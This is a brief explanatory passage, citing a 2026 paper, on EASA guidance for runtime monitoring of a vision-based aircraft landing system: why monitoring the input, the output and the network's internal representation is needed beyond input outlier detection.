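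According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance on runtime monitoring covers the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. An image can look valid and produce a confident answer even though the network has not picked up the features it needs, such as the runway markings. An outlier detector that checks only the input cannot catch this, so a landing system also needs to monitor the output and the internal representation.
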